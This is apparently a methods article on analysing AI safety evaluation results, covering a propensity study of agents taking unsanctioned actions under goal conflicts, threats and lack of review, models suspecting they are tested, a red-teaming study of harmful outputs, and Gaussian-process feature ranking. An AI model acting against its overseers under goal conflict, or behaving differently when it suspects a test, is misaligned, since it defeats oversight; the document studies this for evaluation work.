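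The propensity study's published counts show no failures for 74 of the 253 combinations of model and environment, even though the researchers had rewritten environments to produce failures. Those combinations provide almost no information about the effects of features, because a very low intercept fits their results whatever the other coefficients are. All 678 of GPT-5's failures came from one environment, so the effects estimated for that model describe little beyond that environment.

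### Results of the propensity study

Järviniemi and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and fitted this regression:

log odds of failure = b(model, environment) + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Each F is one of the 12 features, and each c gives a separate number for every value of that feature. GPT-5, acting as the judge, classified 132,669 of the 628,653 runs (21%) as failures. Some combinations of model and environment had far more runs than others, so the researchers reweighted the data to count each of the 23 models equally and to give less weight to environments built from the same scenario. They call the reweighting "somewhat unprincipled" but consider it better than letting the most heavily sampled combinations dominate.

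They labelled six of the features strategic, because these affect whether misbehaviour would serve an agent's goals:

- whether the agent has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the agent faces a threat
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its reasoning is private

The non-strategic features were instructions about misaligned behaviour, independence and how to reason, along with the amount of irrelevant content, the date, and the tag for written reasoning.

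The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult humans. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, gives odds ratios of about 1.5 for goal instructions and goal conflicts. It describes this as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the failure rate, but an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise the study's overall rate of 21% to 28.5%, a 1.36-fold increase.

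Whether the unsanctioned action would work had only a small effect. The researchers regard this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models. They also point out that the models may not have noticed whether the action would work, because the signals were often subtle, while the goal conflicts could run to several paragraphs.

#### Consistency of the effects

The team also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. When goal instructions or goal conflicts had a significant effect, they increased failures, as expected, 92% of the time. The researchers conclude that these effects reflect a general tendency of the models rather than quirks of particular environments. The 92% figure supports this conclusion, but it excludes regressions that found no clear effect, and the 11 environments are variations on only six scenarios. The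 effects of threats and private reasoning were less consistent, and the effect of human review was less consistent still.

#### Strategic and non-strategic features

To compare the two groups of features, the team fitted four regressions to each model's results: one with the strategic features (A), one with the non-strategic features (B), one with all 12 (C), and one with only the intercepts (D). Using these letters for the log-likelihoods, the strategic share is

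[(A − D) + (C − B)] / [2(C − D)]

The strategic features' share is the average improvement in log-likelihood from adding them to a regression with no features and to one with only the non-strategic features, divided by the total improvement from adding all 12 features. With invented values of A = −1,900, B = −1,880, C = −1,800 and D = −2,000, adding the strategic features improves the log-likelihood by 100 (A − D) in the first case and by 80 (C − B) in the second. The average is 90, which is 45% of the total improvement of 200 (C − D).

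The real shares averaged slightly above half, and most fell between 30% and 70% across the 17 models with enough evidence, so the two groups of features had roughly equal explanatory power. Strategic features accounted for about half of what the regression could explain, although the UK AI Security Institute describes this as about half of all changes in behaviour. The institute acknowledges that a different choice of features might have given a different split.

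The split also depends on how often each value appeared. Only 15% of runs contained an instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned behaviour. An instruction with the same odds ratio would have improved the log-likelihood more if it had appeared in half of the runs. The measure is not corrected for the number of coefficients, which favours the non-strategic group because its features have more values. The researchers expect that a correction would have raised the strategic share slightly.

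To compare more and less capable models, the team measured each feature's importance by summing the absolute values of its coefficients. They warn that this favours features with many values. A yes/no feature with coefficients of +0.2 and −0.2 would total 0.4. A date with eight possible values and no real effect could total 0.8 if random error moved each coefficient by 0.1, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The sum is useful for comparing one feature across models, but not for ranking features.

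#### What the goal-conflict effect means

The team found no clear trend in the overall role of strategic features as models became more capable, though more capable models did seem more sensitive to goal conflicts. Much of this difference came from one environment, in which a user tells the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as a failure. The Claude 4.5 models almost never failed without a goal conflict, so the size of the odds ratio there also depends heavily on the prior.

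When there was a conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification before sending anything. The researchers say this may be benign, since greater tension between instructions is a good reason to ask. They reran the analysis without the four environments where the failures were most ambiguous, including this one, and the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts were much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The experiment shows that adding a conflict changed how often the judge recorded a failure, but the regression can't explain why the models behaved as they did.

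Some models also suspected that they were being tested. A judge model read 6,794 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 and found that Opus 4.5 suspected a test, or considered the possibility, in 30% of them. In a regression with suspicion as the outcome, goal conflicts raised the odds of suspicion for the Claude 4.5 models, at most doubling them. Part of a conflict's effect on failures could therefore come from making the scenario look like a test, and that part might not carry over to real use. Adding suspicion as a feature in the regression for failures wouldn't settle this, because the researchers did not assign suspicion at random. They considered such a regression but found that their data provided little evidence either way.

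### Differences between prompts

The propensity study had intercepts for models and environments but not for individual prompts, which Van Doren and Ford included. Their 26 red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful outputs, wrote 726 prompts and sent each one to all four models. Seventeen annotators rated the responses for harm. The regression included the model, prompt format, type of harm, attack strategy, and how the red teamer carried out that strategy. It also had random intercepts for prompts and for participants, whom the main text describes as the annotators.

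The prompt intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.92 in log odds, and those for participants had one of 0.66. If a model produces a harmful response to a typical prompt 10% of the time, the rate would be about 43% on a prompt one standard deviation above average and 1.6% on a prompt one standard deviation below. The equivalent range for participants is about 5% to 18%.

These differences remain after the regression accounts for the listed features, so two prompts with the same strategy, format and type of harm can have very different failure rates. Wording is probably part of the reason, but the prompt intercepts also capture the effects of the exact request and anything else the features left out. Some of the variation may be chance, because each model answered each prompt only once.

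Large differences between prompts also change the meaning of the estimated rates. The regression gives the rate for a prompt with an average intercept, which can be far from the average rate over all prompts:

| Model | Raw rate of harmful responses | Estimate for a typical prompt | Estimate averaged over prompts and participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 3% | 9% |
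| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 72% | 64% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 31% | 37% |

The last column applies a standard approximation to the published variances, and its values are close to the raw rates. A company estimating how many harmful responses to expect from a similar set of prompts should use the averaged rate, because the rate for a typical prompt would make GPT-4o look almost three times safer than it was.

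Prompt differences also limit how precisely an evaluation can estimate the effects of features that vary only between prompts. The standard errors for attack strategies were between 0.41 and 0.80, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 for differences between models. Comparisons between models are more precise because every model received the same prompts. But the standard errors for model differences are probably too low. The published log-likelihood implies that the regression treated each of the 47,408 ratings as a separate observation, although each response received about 16 ratings and the regression had no intercept for responses.

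### Checking the fit

A regression always produces coefficients, even if the features barely predict failures. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models play a game on a grid, where they collect keys and leave through a door. They fitted a logistic regression for each of four models to predict wins from nine features, including the grid's width, errors in what the model could see, and the distance to the door. The regressions predicted the outcome correctly about 60% of the time on average, and the paper uses their coefficients to explain why each model failed.

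That accuracy is too low to support much interpretation. In the main set of games, the four models lost 59% to 71% of the time, so always predicting a loss would have been right in about 63% of games. The regressions also used games from a second set of tests, so the exact baseline is uncertain, but there is little sign that the features improved the predictions.

Combining the two sets also made the features correlated, because the main games included every difficulty at once, while the second set switched off all but one. A coefficient could therefore partly reflect the difference between the two sets.

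The second set also suggested that some effects were nonlinear. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it to a fixed location every ten steps, but did worse when this happened somewhat less often. A single coefficient can't describe a pattern that falls and then rises. But the pattern may be noise, because each point came from only five games and could have a standard error of more than 20 percentage points.

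Accuracy is an even worse guide when failures are rare. In the inbox example, always predicting a pass is right 94% of the time. Knowing the true failure rate for each of the four combinations of conflict and review wouldn't improve that accuracy, because even the worst combination fails only 16% of the time. Log-likelihood is more informative because it improves as the predicted probabilities move closer to the true rates. Over 1,000 inbox runs, using the four true rates improves it by about 26 compared with predicting a 6% chance of failure every time.

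The regression without an interaction achieves about 24 of those 26, even though it gets the effect of human review wrong when there is no conflict. A good overall fit can therefore hide an important error. The analyst should also compare predicted and observed failure rates for important combinations of features, preferably on runs not used to fit the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a random subset of their scenarios 30 times each, for a few combinations of model and environment, to estimate how well anyone could predict failures from the scenario settings. Their 12-feature regression often fell far short of this limit. A larger regression, which added features specific to each environment and the particular goal the agent received, achieved about half of the possible improvement on average.

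Interactions between features may account for some of the rest. The researchers ran only an exploratory test for them, checking whether the effect of knowing an action would work was larger when the agent had a goal, no oversight or certain reasoning instructions. They found no significant interactions and did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be small and hard to estimate. The regression fitted gpt-oss-120b poorly in an environment where the model reviews transcripts for signs of cheating. The researchers believe this was because the random choice of transcripts, which neither regression included as a feature, had a large effect on the model's behaviour.

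## Ranking features with automatic relevance determination

Logistic regression can fit only the patterns the analyst specifies, so a single coefficient for prompt length will miss a peak in failures at medium lengths. A Gaussian process learns the shape of the relationship from the results, including any interactions. It mainly assumes that similar inputs have similar failure rates. *Automatic relevance determination* (ARD) estimates how much a difference in each feature affects that similarity, and ranks the features accordingly.

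### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. In the inbox example, the unknown function f(x) could be the log odds of failure on input x, measured relative to the average. Before running any tests, the analyst assumes that the values of f at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This distribution has a mean, usually zero, and a covariance for every pair of inputs. The formula for the covariance is the *kernel*. For a single input such as prompt length, the most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

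k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ_f² is the variance of f, which sets how far the log odds typically differ from the average, and ℓ is the *lengthscale*. If the lengthscale is 1,000 words, the log odds at 1,000 and 1,500 words have a correlation of 0.88, so a result at one length is a good guide to the other. At 1,000 and 3,000 words, the correlation is only 0.14.

Test results turn this prior distribution into a posterior one. Suppose the testers estimate the log odds at 1,000 words and get a value one unit above average, with a noise variance of 0.25. The predictions are then:

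| Prompt length | Predicted log odds, relative to average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1,500 words | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 3,000 words | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The prediction at 1,000 words is 0.8 rather than 1 because part of the measured excess is probably noise. At 3,000 words, the prediction is nearly back to the average, and the standard deviation is almost as large as it was before the test.

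With N results, the predictions for a new input x* are:

mean = k*ᵀ K_y⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ K_y⁻¹ k*

The vector y holds the results, and k* holds the covariances between x* and each tested input. K_y is the N × N matrix of covariances among the tested inputs, with the noise variance σ_n² added to the diagonal. The mean is a weighted sum of the results. The variance is its prior value minus an amount that depends on how closely the tested inputs resemble x*.

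The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* describes the method as nearly unbeatable when the relationship is fairly smooth and the noise fairly low. Safety evaluations sometimes fail to meet one or both conditions.

### A lengthscale for each feature

The ARD kernel gives each of the D features its own lengthscale:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ [(x₁ − x₁′)²/ℓ₁² + … + (x_D − x_D′)²/ℓ_D²])

The exponential of a sum is a product, so each feature contributes one factor to the covariance. As a feature's lengthscale ℓ grows, its factor approaches 1 for every pair of inputs, and two scenarios that differ only in that feature have almost the same predicted failure rate. The usual measure of relevance is therefore 1/ℓ.

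Cai demonstrates this with 120 simulated observations of a function with two inputs, where only the first affects the outcome. The fitted lengthscale was about 1.7 for the relevant input and about 140 for the irrelevant one. A three-unit difference between two observations on the relevant input reduces their covariance by 79%, while the same difference on the irrelevant input reduces it by about 0.02%.

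MacKay's original version, for neural networks, gave each input's outgoing connections their own prior variance. He estimated these variances from the data, so that the connections from an irrelevant input would shrink towards zero. Neal's version averages over many plausible values of the variances. In the mid-1990s, *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, by Williams and Rasmussen, applied the same idea to the kernel of a Gaussian process.

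### Learning the lengthscales

The standard way to choose the lengthscales is to maximise the *marginal likelihood*. This is the probability of the observed results given the lengthscales and variances, averaged over all the functions that the process allows. Its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ K_y⁻¹ y − ½ log |K_y| − (N/2) log 2π

The first term measures *data fit*. It is close to zero when the results look typical of the functions the kernel allows, and very negative when they don't. The second term is a *complexity penalty*. The penalty is larger when the kernel allows a wider variety of results, because this makes the determinant |K_y| larger. The third term is a constant.

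A small example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose two inbox scenarios are identical except that one has a deadline. Let σ_f² be 1 and the noise variance be 0.1. With a very short lengthscale for the deadline, the covariance between the two scenarios is close to 0. With a very long one, it is close to 1. The table leaves out the constant:

| Results, relative to average | Lengthscale | Data fit | Complexity | Total |
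|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | Very short | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1 and 0.5 | Very long | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 1 and −1 | Very short | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 1 and −1 | Very long | −10.0 | +0.8 | −9.2 |

In the first pair of rows, noise could easily explain the difference between the results. The short lengthscale fits slightly better, but it also allows many results that didn't happen, so the long lengthscale scores higher overall. In the second pair, the results are too far apart for noise to plausibly explain the difference, and only a short lengthscale can account for them.

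The penalty exists because probabilities must add up to 1. A kernel that can produce many different sets of results has to spread its probability across them, so it assigns less to the results the testers got. A short lengthscale on an irrelevant feature adds variety without helping to explain those results. Cai points out that averaging over functions is essential. If the software instead searched for the single best function and lengthscales together, it could shorten every lengthscale until the function fit all the noise.

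#### The gradient

Software climbs the marginal likelihood by following its gradient. For any parameter θ of the kernel, this is

∂ log p(y)/∂θ = ½ tr[(ααᵀ − K_y⁻¹) ∂K_y/∂θ], where α = K_y⁻¹y

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Because these matrices are symmetric, the formula amounts to going through every pair of results, multiplying the bracket's entry for that pair by the change in their covariance, and adding everything up. When θ is the lengthscale of feature d, the change in covariance between results i and j is

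∂K_ij/∂ℓ_d = K_ij (x_di − x_dj)² / ℓ_d³

This is never negative. Lengthening a lengthscale increases the covariance between inputs that differ on that feature and leaves other pairs as they were.

The ααᵀ part comes from the data-fit term. Each entry of α is proportional to the gap between one result and the prediction from all the other results. If two scenarios that differ on the feature both fail more often than predicted, the product of their entries is positive, which pushes toward a longer lengthscale. If one fails more often than predicted and the other less often, the product is negative and pushes toward a shorter one. The K_y⁻¹ part comes from the complexity penalty and always pushes toward a longer lengthscale for this kernel.

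In the deadline example, suppose the current lengthscale gives a covariance of 0.5. If the two results are 1 and 0.5, the slope of the log marginal likelihood with respect to the covariance is 0.05 from the data-fit term plus 0.52 from the complexity term. The sum is positive, so the lengthscale grows. If the results are 1 and −1, the data-fit slope is −2.78 and the complexity slope is still 0.52, so the sum is negative and the lengthscale shrinks.

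An irrelevant feature produces no systematic differences between results, so the data-fit part is weak and the complexity part dominates, which increases the lengthscale. This effect weakens as the lengthscale grows because ℓ³ is in the denominator, which is why the lengthscale of Cai's inert input stopped at about 140 instead of going to infinity.

### Fitting the model

Cai sets out the usual procedure:

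1. Subtract the average from the results, and scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Start each lengthscale near the median distance between pairs of inputs along that feature.
3. Follow the gradient uphill, adjusting the logarithms of the parameters so that the parameters stay positive.
4. Repeat from several random starting points, and keep the solution with the highest marginal likelihood.
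5. Read 1/ℓ as the relevance of each feature.

Scaling matters because a lengthscale has the same units as its feature. A lengthscale of 1,500 words is the same as one of 1.5 thousand words, but the number 1,500 would make prompt length look a thousand times less relevant than 1.5 would. If the inbox prompts are spread evenly between 300 and 3,000 words, the standard deviation is about 780 words, so a lengthscale of 2 on the scaled feature is about 1,560 words.

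The median distance does not always work as a starting value for on/off features. If a goal conflict appears in 75% of scenarios, most pairs of scenarios have the same setting, so the median distance is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The distance between the on and off settings is a sensible alternative.

Restarts are necessary because the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, each with a different set of apparently relevant features. Two analysts with the same data and model could therefore publish different rankings. If most starts reach the same likelihood and the same ranking, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the search. If they reach very different likelihoods, the software is getting stuck at lower peaks and more starts are needed. If they reach nearly the same likelihood with different rankings, the data aren't enough to choose between those rankings, and analysts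 should report this. Analysts can instead put a prior on the lengthscales and sample many plausible sets of values, as Neal did. This gives each relevance a range instead of a single number, but takes far more computing time.

Even a single fit can be slow, because each step involves factorising an N × N matrix, and doubling N multiplies the time by about eight. Cai puts the practical limit for exact calculations at a few thousand observations, and considers ARD most reliable with up to about 20 inputs. The inbox evaluation has only seven features, but its 320,000 runs would far exceed the limit on observations. Those runs cover 640 combinations of switches and prompt lengths, so the analyst can reduce the matrix to 640 rows by combining the runs of each combination into one count of failures. The model then has to allow for extra variation in a count if the runs behind it used different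 wordings.

#### A robot arm with six inputs

An early test by Williams and Rasmussen shows what a fitted ranking looks like. They predicted the position of a simulated robot arm from 200 examples. Two of the inputs were the angles that determined the position. Another two were copies of those angles with small random errors, and the last two were random numbers with no connection to the arm. For one of the arm's two coordinates, their fitted weights correspond to these values:

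| Input | Lengthscale | Relevance (1/ℓ) |
|---|---|---|
| First angle | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| Second angle | 2.1 | 0.49 |
| Inexact copy of an angle | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Inexact copy of an angle | 38 | 0.026 |
| Random number | 660 | 0.0015 |
| Random number | 770 | 0.0013 |

The ranking is correct, and the four unnecessary inputs barely affected the predictions. The squared error was 1.138 with all six inputs and 1.126 with only the two angles, where the best possible error was about 1.

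But one of the copies has half the relevance of a real angle, even though the arm's position doesn't depend on it. So a feature can look relevant only because it closely tracks one that drives failures, which is another reason to set features at random.

### Pass/fail results

The formulas so far assume that each result is the true value plus normally distributed noise of constant variance. A single run of an inbox scenario gives a 0 or a 1, and its variance depends on the failure rate. The variance is about 0.02 when the agent fails 2% of the time and 0.13 when it fails 16% of the time.

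#### A latent function

The standard solution is to keep the Gaussian process for the log odds and add a logistic link:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

This is logistic regression with f(x) in place of b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ. Nobody observes f directly, so statisticians call it a *latent* function. The ARD kernel and the meaning of its lengthscales stay the same.

Pass/fail results are not normally distributed, so the exact formulas for the predictions and the marginal likelihood no longer apply, and software has to approximate both. One approach finds the most probable values of f and treats the uncertainty around them as normally distributed. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, notes that with a logistic link the log likelihood has a unique maximum, so this step can't stop at a merely local maximum, though the search for lengthscales still can. Another approach, *variational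 inference*, searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. The textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* gives detailed algorithms for both numerical and pass/fail outcomes.

#### Transforming the results

A simpler option is to convert the results into log odds and fit an ordinary Gaussian process. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, did this for a neural network that detects runways from an aircraft's camera. The log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so they replaced 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, a failure becomes +4.6 and a pass becomes −4.6. They then fitted the process, used it to choose which simulated landing approaches to test next, and converted its predictions back into probabilities.

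The search varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and found 571 failures in 999 runs. Random sampling of ordinary approaches would have found about six, because the estimated failure probability in normal operation was 0.58%. The study did not rank the two inputs, because it gave them one shared lengthscale, fixed in advance. A version with ARD would learn a separate lengthscale for each input.

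The transformation works well for a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, but poorly for a language model agent. If an agent fails 10% of the time on some scenario, its transformed results over many runs average 0.1 × 4.6 − 0.9 × 4.6, or about −3.7, which converts back to a failure rate of 1.5%. A true rate of 2% would become 0.2%. When the same input could either pass or fail, Moss and colleagues avoided this error by calculating the overall failure probability from weighted outcomes of actual runs and using the surrogate only to guide the search.

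The transformation also does not improve the lengthscales. It replaces two values with two others, so once the analyst centres the results, the fitted lengthscales are the same as those from the original 0s and 1s.

A better version transforms failure rates instead of single outcomes. If a scenario fails in 2 of 20 runs, the analyst can add half a failure and half a pass to the counts, then enter log(2.5/18.5), or −2.0, with a noise variance of about 1/2.5 + 1/18.5, or 0.45. A scenario with no failures in 20 runs gets a value of −3.7 and a variance of 2.0, so the model can give it less weight. This approximation is reasonable when most scenarios have at least a few failures. When failures are rarer, or each scenario has only one run, the latent function is the better choice.

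### From a ranking to a selection

ARD gives each feature a relevance score but never sets a score to exactly zero, so the analyst still has to decide which features to report.

#### Cutoffs and gaps

The simplest rule is to report every feature whose relevance is above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.1. In the robot arm example, this would select both angles and one of the copies. But there is no principled reason to choose 0.1, and a cutoff that suits one evaluation may be wrong for another with more noise or fewer runs.

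Another rule sorts the relevances and keeps the features above the largest gap. This works if the relevant and irrelevant features form two separate groups. Otherwise, the selection can depend on whether the gaps are measured on a linear or logarithmic scale. For the robot arm, the largest difference in relevance is between 0.49 and 0.25, so the rule selects only the two angles on a linear scale. The largest ratio is between 0.026 and 0.0015, so the rule also selects both copies on a logarithmic scale.

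#### Inert inputs

A more defensible approach measures how relevant a useless feature would appear. *Variable Selection for Gaussian Process Models in Computer Experiments* (Linkletter, Bingham and colleagues, 2006) adds an artificial input that cannot affect the outcome and uses its estimated relevance as a noise floor for judging the real inputs. It combines this with a *spike-and-slab* prior, which allows a relevance to be exactly zero.

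The inbox testers can create an inert input by tossing a coin for every scenario and never using the result. An inert input should resemble the feature it is compared with. A coin toss works for the deadline switch, but prompt length needs an inert input with a similar spread of values, which is easy to get by shuffling a real feature's column. If the rows include repeated runs of the same scenario, the shuffle has to keep those runs together, or the noise floor will be too low.

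One inert input may not be enough, because it can match the results by chance. In *Generalized Variable Selection Algorithms for Gaussian Process Models by LASSO-like Penalty*, Hu and Dey (2023) refitted the model 20 times with a new inert input each time. They selected a feature if its median score was above a chosen percentile of the 20 inert scores. They developed the method partly for pass/fail data, using a latent function with a logistic link and variational inference.

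To test it, they simulated 500 pass/fail results with 56 independent features, 50 of which had no effect. The table shows how often the method selected each feature over 50 simulations, with the threshold at the 80th percentile. The odds ratios are for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature's odds ratio | Selected, no prior on relevance | Selected, with a prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 14% | 100% |
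| 0.37 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.61 | 12% | 98% |
| 1.28 | 12% | 68% |
| 1.13 | 18% | 24% |
| 1.06 | 18% | 4% |
| No effect | 17% | 5% |

Without a prior on the lengthscales, the method did little better than chance, even for features that nearly tripled the odds. The model had so many lengthscales to adjust that it could fit the noise, and even the inert inputs looked relevant. A prior that favours long lengthscales solved most of the problem. An analyst with pass/fail data and dozens of features should therefore not rely on maximising the marginal likelihood without a prior.

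A higher percentile produces fewer false selections but misses more real drivers. Raising it from the 80th to the 90th cut false selections from 5% to 1%, but the method then found the feature with an odds ratio of 1.28 only 48% of the time. The failure rate in these simulations was about 50%. If an agent failed 6% of the time, 500 runs would contain about 30 failures, and the method would probably miss more drivers.

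In this simulation, every feature had a linear effect on the log odds, as logistic regression assumes. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary logistic regression with a 5% significance test would have found the feature with an odds ratio of 1.28 about 60–65% of the time. The Gaussian process did about as well, so its flexibility brought no benefit here and did little harm.

The advantage appears when effects are not linear. In another simulation, Hu and Dey made the log odds highest at the average value of two features and lower on either side. A straight line fitted to this pattern is flat, so a logistic regression with one coefficient per feature would usually miss both. Their method found the two features in 94% and 100% of simulations, again with the threshold at the 80th percentile. Prompt length could affect the inbox agent in this way. On/off features have no curve to find, so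 for them the main attraction of a Gaussian process is that it can pick up interactions nobody thought to include.

#### Knockoffs

Inert inputs give a reasonable threshold but no guarantee about how many of the selected features are false. *Knockoffs*, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues extended to a wide range of models in 2018, can provide such a guarantee. The analyst creates an artificial partner for every feature. The partners must have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but no connection to the outcome once the real features are known.

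Such partners are difficult to build for most observational data but easy to build for a randomised evaluation. If the testers drew every feature at random and independently, they can draw a second set of values in the same way and leave them unused.

The analyst fits one model to all the features and their knockoffs, and subtracts each knockoff's relevance from that of its feature. A feature with no effect is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least some margin t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features win by at least t. The analyst chooses the smallest t for which

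(1 + number that lose by at least t) / (number that win by at least t) ≤ q

and selects the features that win by at least t. On average, at most a share q of the selected features will be false. This share is the *false discovery rate*. The guarantee holds even if the Gaussian process fits badly, provided that the runs are independent and the model treats each feature and its knockoff alike.

The 1 in the formula makes the method impractical for short lists of features. With q = 10%, at least ten features must beat their knockoffs before the analyst can select any. The inbox evaluation has only seven features, so the analyst could never select one at that level, and the propensity study would need at least ten of its 12 features to beat their knockoffs. With q = 20%, the inbox evaluation would still need at least five of its seven. For evaluations of this size, repeated inert inputs are more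 useful.

Knockoffs are better suited to hundreds of candidate features, such as labels that a language model has assigned to existing prompts. But nobody randomized those features, so the analyst has to model how they depend on one another before building the knockoffs. Knockoffs also double the number of lengthscales, which makes the process harder to fit. Cai describes the use of knockoffs with kernel methods as an active area of research.

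## How smoothness, noise and many inputs distort the ranking

Comparing a feature with an inert input or a knockoff can show that its relevance is larger than chance would produce. But a feature with a higher ARD score may still matter less than one with a lower score, because the scores come from lengthscales, which can be short for reasons other than a large effect on failures.

### Curved effects look more relevant

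A lengthscale reflects how quickly the failure rate changes along a feature, not how much it changes in total. Suppose the log odds of failure rise steadily by 2 as inbox prompts go from 300 to 3,000 words, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. Suppose the testers also vary the time of day on the messages, and the log odds go up and down by 0.2 several times over 24 hours. Prompt length matters far more, but the Gaussian process can fit its steady rise with a long lengthscale, while following the small wave requires a short one. With enough runs to detect the wave, a ranking by 1/ℓ would put time of day first.

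Piironen and Vehtari documented this bias in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2016). Paananen, Piironen and colleagues tested it in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive* (2017), using a simulated outcome that was the sum of eight effects, one per input, plus a little noise. All eight inputs were equally important because each contributed the same variance, but their effects ranged in shape from an almost straight line to a full wave. They fitted an ARD model to each of 200 data sets of 300 points. When the inputs were spread evenly over their range, ARD favoured the curved effects so strongly that half of the inputs had a relevance close to zero.

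The same team proposed two measures that use the fitted model's predictions instead of its lengthscales:

- The *KL method* moves one feature by a tiny amount and measures how much the predicted distribution of outcomes changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.
- The *VAR method* varies one feature over its plausible values, given the other features, and calculates the variance of the model's average prediction.

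Both methods repeat this at every tested input and average the results. They gave all eight effects nearly equal relevance when the inputs were normally distributed. With uniformly distributed inputs, they still favoured the curved effects, though less than ARD did.

The KL method is still biased because, with normal noise, it roughly measures the average steepness of the fitted curve. With uniform inputs, the true curve for the full wave is on average about 1.6 times as steep as the one for the straightest effect. With normal inputs the ratio is only about 1.2, because most inputs fall near the middle of the range, where even the wave is fairly straight. The VAR method assumes normally distributed inputs, which may be why it also did worse on uniform ones. Testers who draw prompt lengths evenly between 300 and 3,000 words have uniform inputs, the less favourable case for both methods.

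The new measures, KL and VAR, also did better than ARD on real data. Paananen and colleagues refitted the model on four regression data sets and one binary classification data set, using only the top-ranked features. The features chosen by KL and VAR generally gave better predictions than ARD's, especially when the model used only a few. Their rankings were also more stable on most of the data sets. Across 50 random training sets of Boston housing data, KL and VAR usually ranked the same feature first, while ARD ranked each of three other features first almost equally often.

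The KL and VAR methods add little computation to fitting the model. With n observations and p features, the KL method takes time proportional to pn³ and the VAR method pn², while one factorisation of the covariance matrix takes n³. For 40 features, the KL method therefore takes roughly as long as 40 factorisations, while fitting the lengthscales with ten restarts can easily take 1,000. The *projection* method of Piironen and Vehtari searches for a small set of features that predicts almost as well as the full model. It may rank features more accurately, but its computation time grows with p²n³.

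Prediction-based measures have also drawn criticism, some of it from their inventors. Sebenius, Paananen and Vehtari (2022), in *Feature Collapsing for Gaussian Process Variable Ranking*, call the existing ones "heavily biased" and offer Feature Collapsing as an unbiased replacement that takes little compute. They also say there is no consensus on how best to measure relevance in a Gaussian process. To choose between these methods, an analyst can simulate results with known drivers, using the same features and number of runs as the real evaluation, and see which method recovers the right ranking.

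On/off features have no curve, so their lengthscales mostly reflect the difference between the two settings. But the usual scaling to a standard deviation of 1 puts those settings 2 units apart if the feature is on in half the scenarios, and 3.3 units apart if it is on in 10%. If two such features have the same effect, the rarer one gets a lengthscale about 1.7 times as long and looks 40% less relevant. Coding every on/off feature as 0 or 1, without further scaling, avoids this.

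### Sharp triggers

ARD gives each feature one lengthscale for its whole range, which works poorly if the failure rate is flat almost everywhere and jumps at one point. Suppose the inbox agent fails 2% of the time on prompts below 2,000 words and 30% of the time on longer ones, perhaps because it loses track of its instructions.

With a lengthscale of 1,000 words, the log odds at 1,900 and 2,100 words have a correlation of 0.98, so the model predicts almost the same failure rate at both. It will smooth the jump into a gradual slope, with too many predicted failures just below 2,000 words and too few just above. Reducing that correlation to 0.5 requires a lengthscale of about 170 words, but then a result at 1,000 words provides almost no information about 1,500 words, even though the failure rates there are identical. It would take many more runs to show that the rate is flat over the rest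 of the range, and prompt length would appear to affect failures across its whole range.

Kernels in the *Matérn* family can help somewhat because they allow sharper bends than the squared-exponential kernel, which produces infinitely smooth functions. They also work with ARD, but still have one lengthscale per feature. If the testers suspect a threshold, they can add a yes/no feature for prompts over 2,000 words. To avoid circular analysis, they should choose the threshold from one set of runs and estimate its effect on another.

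A feature can also matter only in a small region, and averaging its relevance over all inputs will hide this. The KL method gives a relevance value at each tested input before averaging, so Paananen and colleagues suggest using these values to find locally important features. They can't reveal a trigger that the model has already smoothed away. A simple check for such smoothing is to group the prompts by length and compare the observed and predicted failure rates in each group.

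### Mixed failure modes

Long (2025) argues in *Embracing Ambiguity* that standard Gaussian processes "may smooth over distinct failure modes". Outputs produced under the same settings can fall into separate groups, such as many harmless responses and a few catastrophic ones. A Gaussian process with normal noise models them as a single spread around an average, which can understate the worst outcomes.

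The evidence comes from a simulation with two settings that control how a model chooses its words. The proportions of three kinds of harm depended on these settings. According to Long, a Gaussian process captured the smooth trends but missed the separate groups and often underestimated the risk of catastrophic outputs, even though its noise could vary. A *mixture model*, which represents the groups explicitly, recovered them. The paper gives no scores for the Gaussian process, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was.

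The argument applies best to evaluations that score the severity of each output. When a judge records only pass or fail, the failure rate p(x) fully describes the distribution of outcomes for a run, so there are no separate groups of scores to miss.

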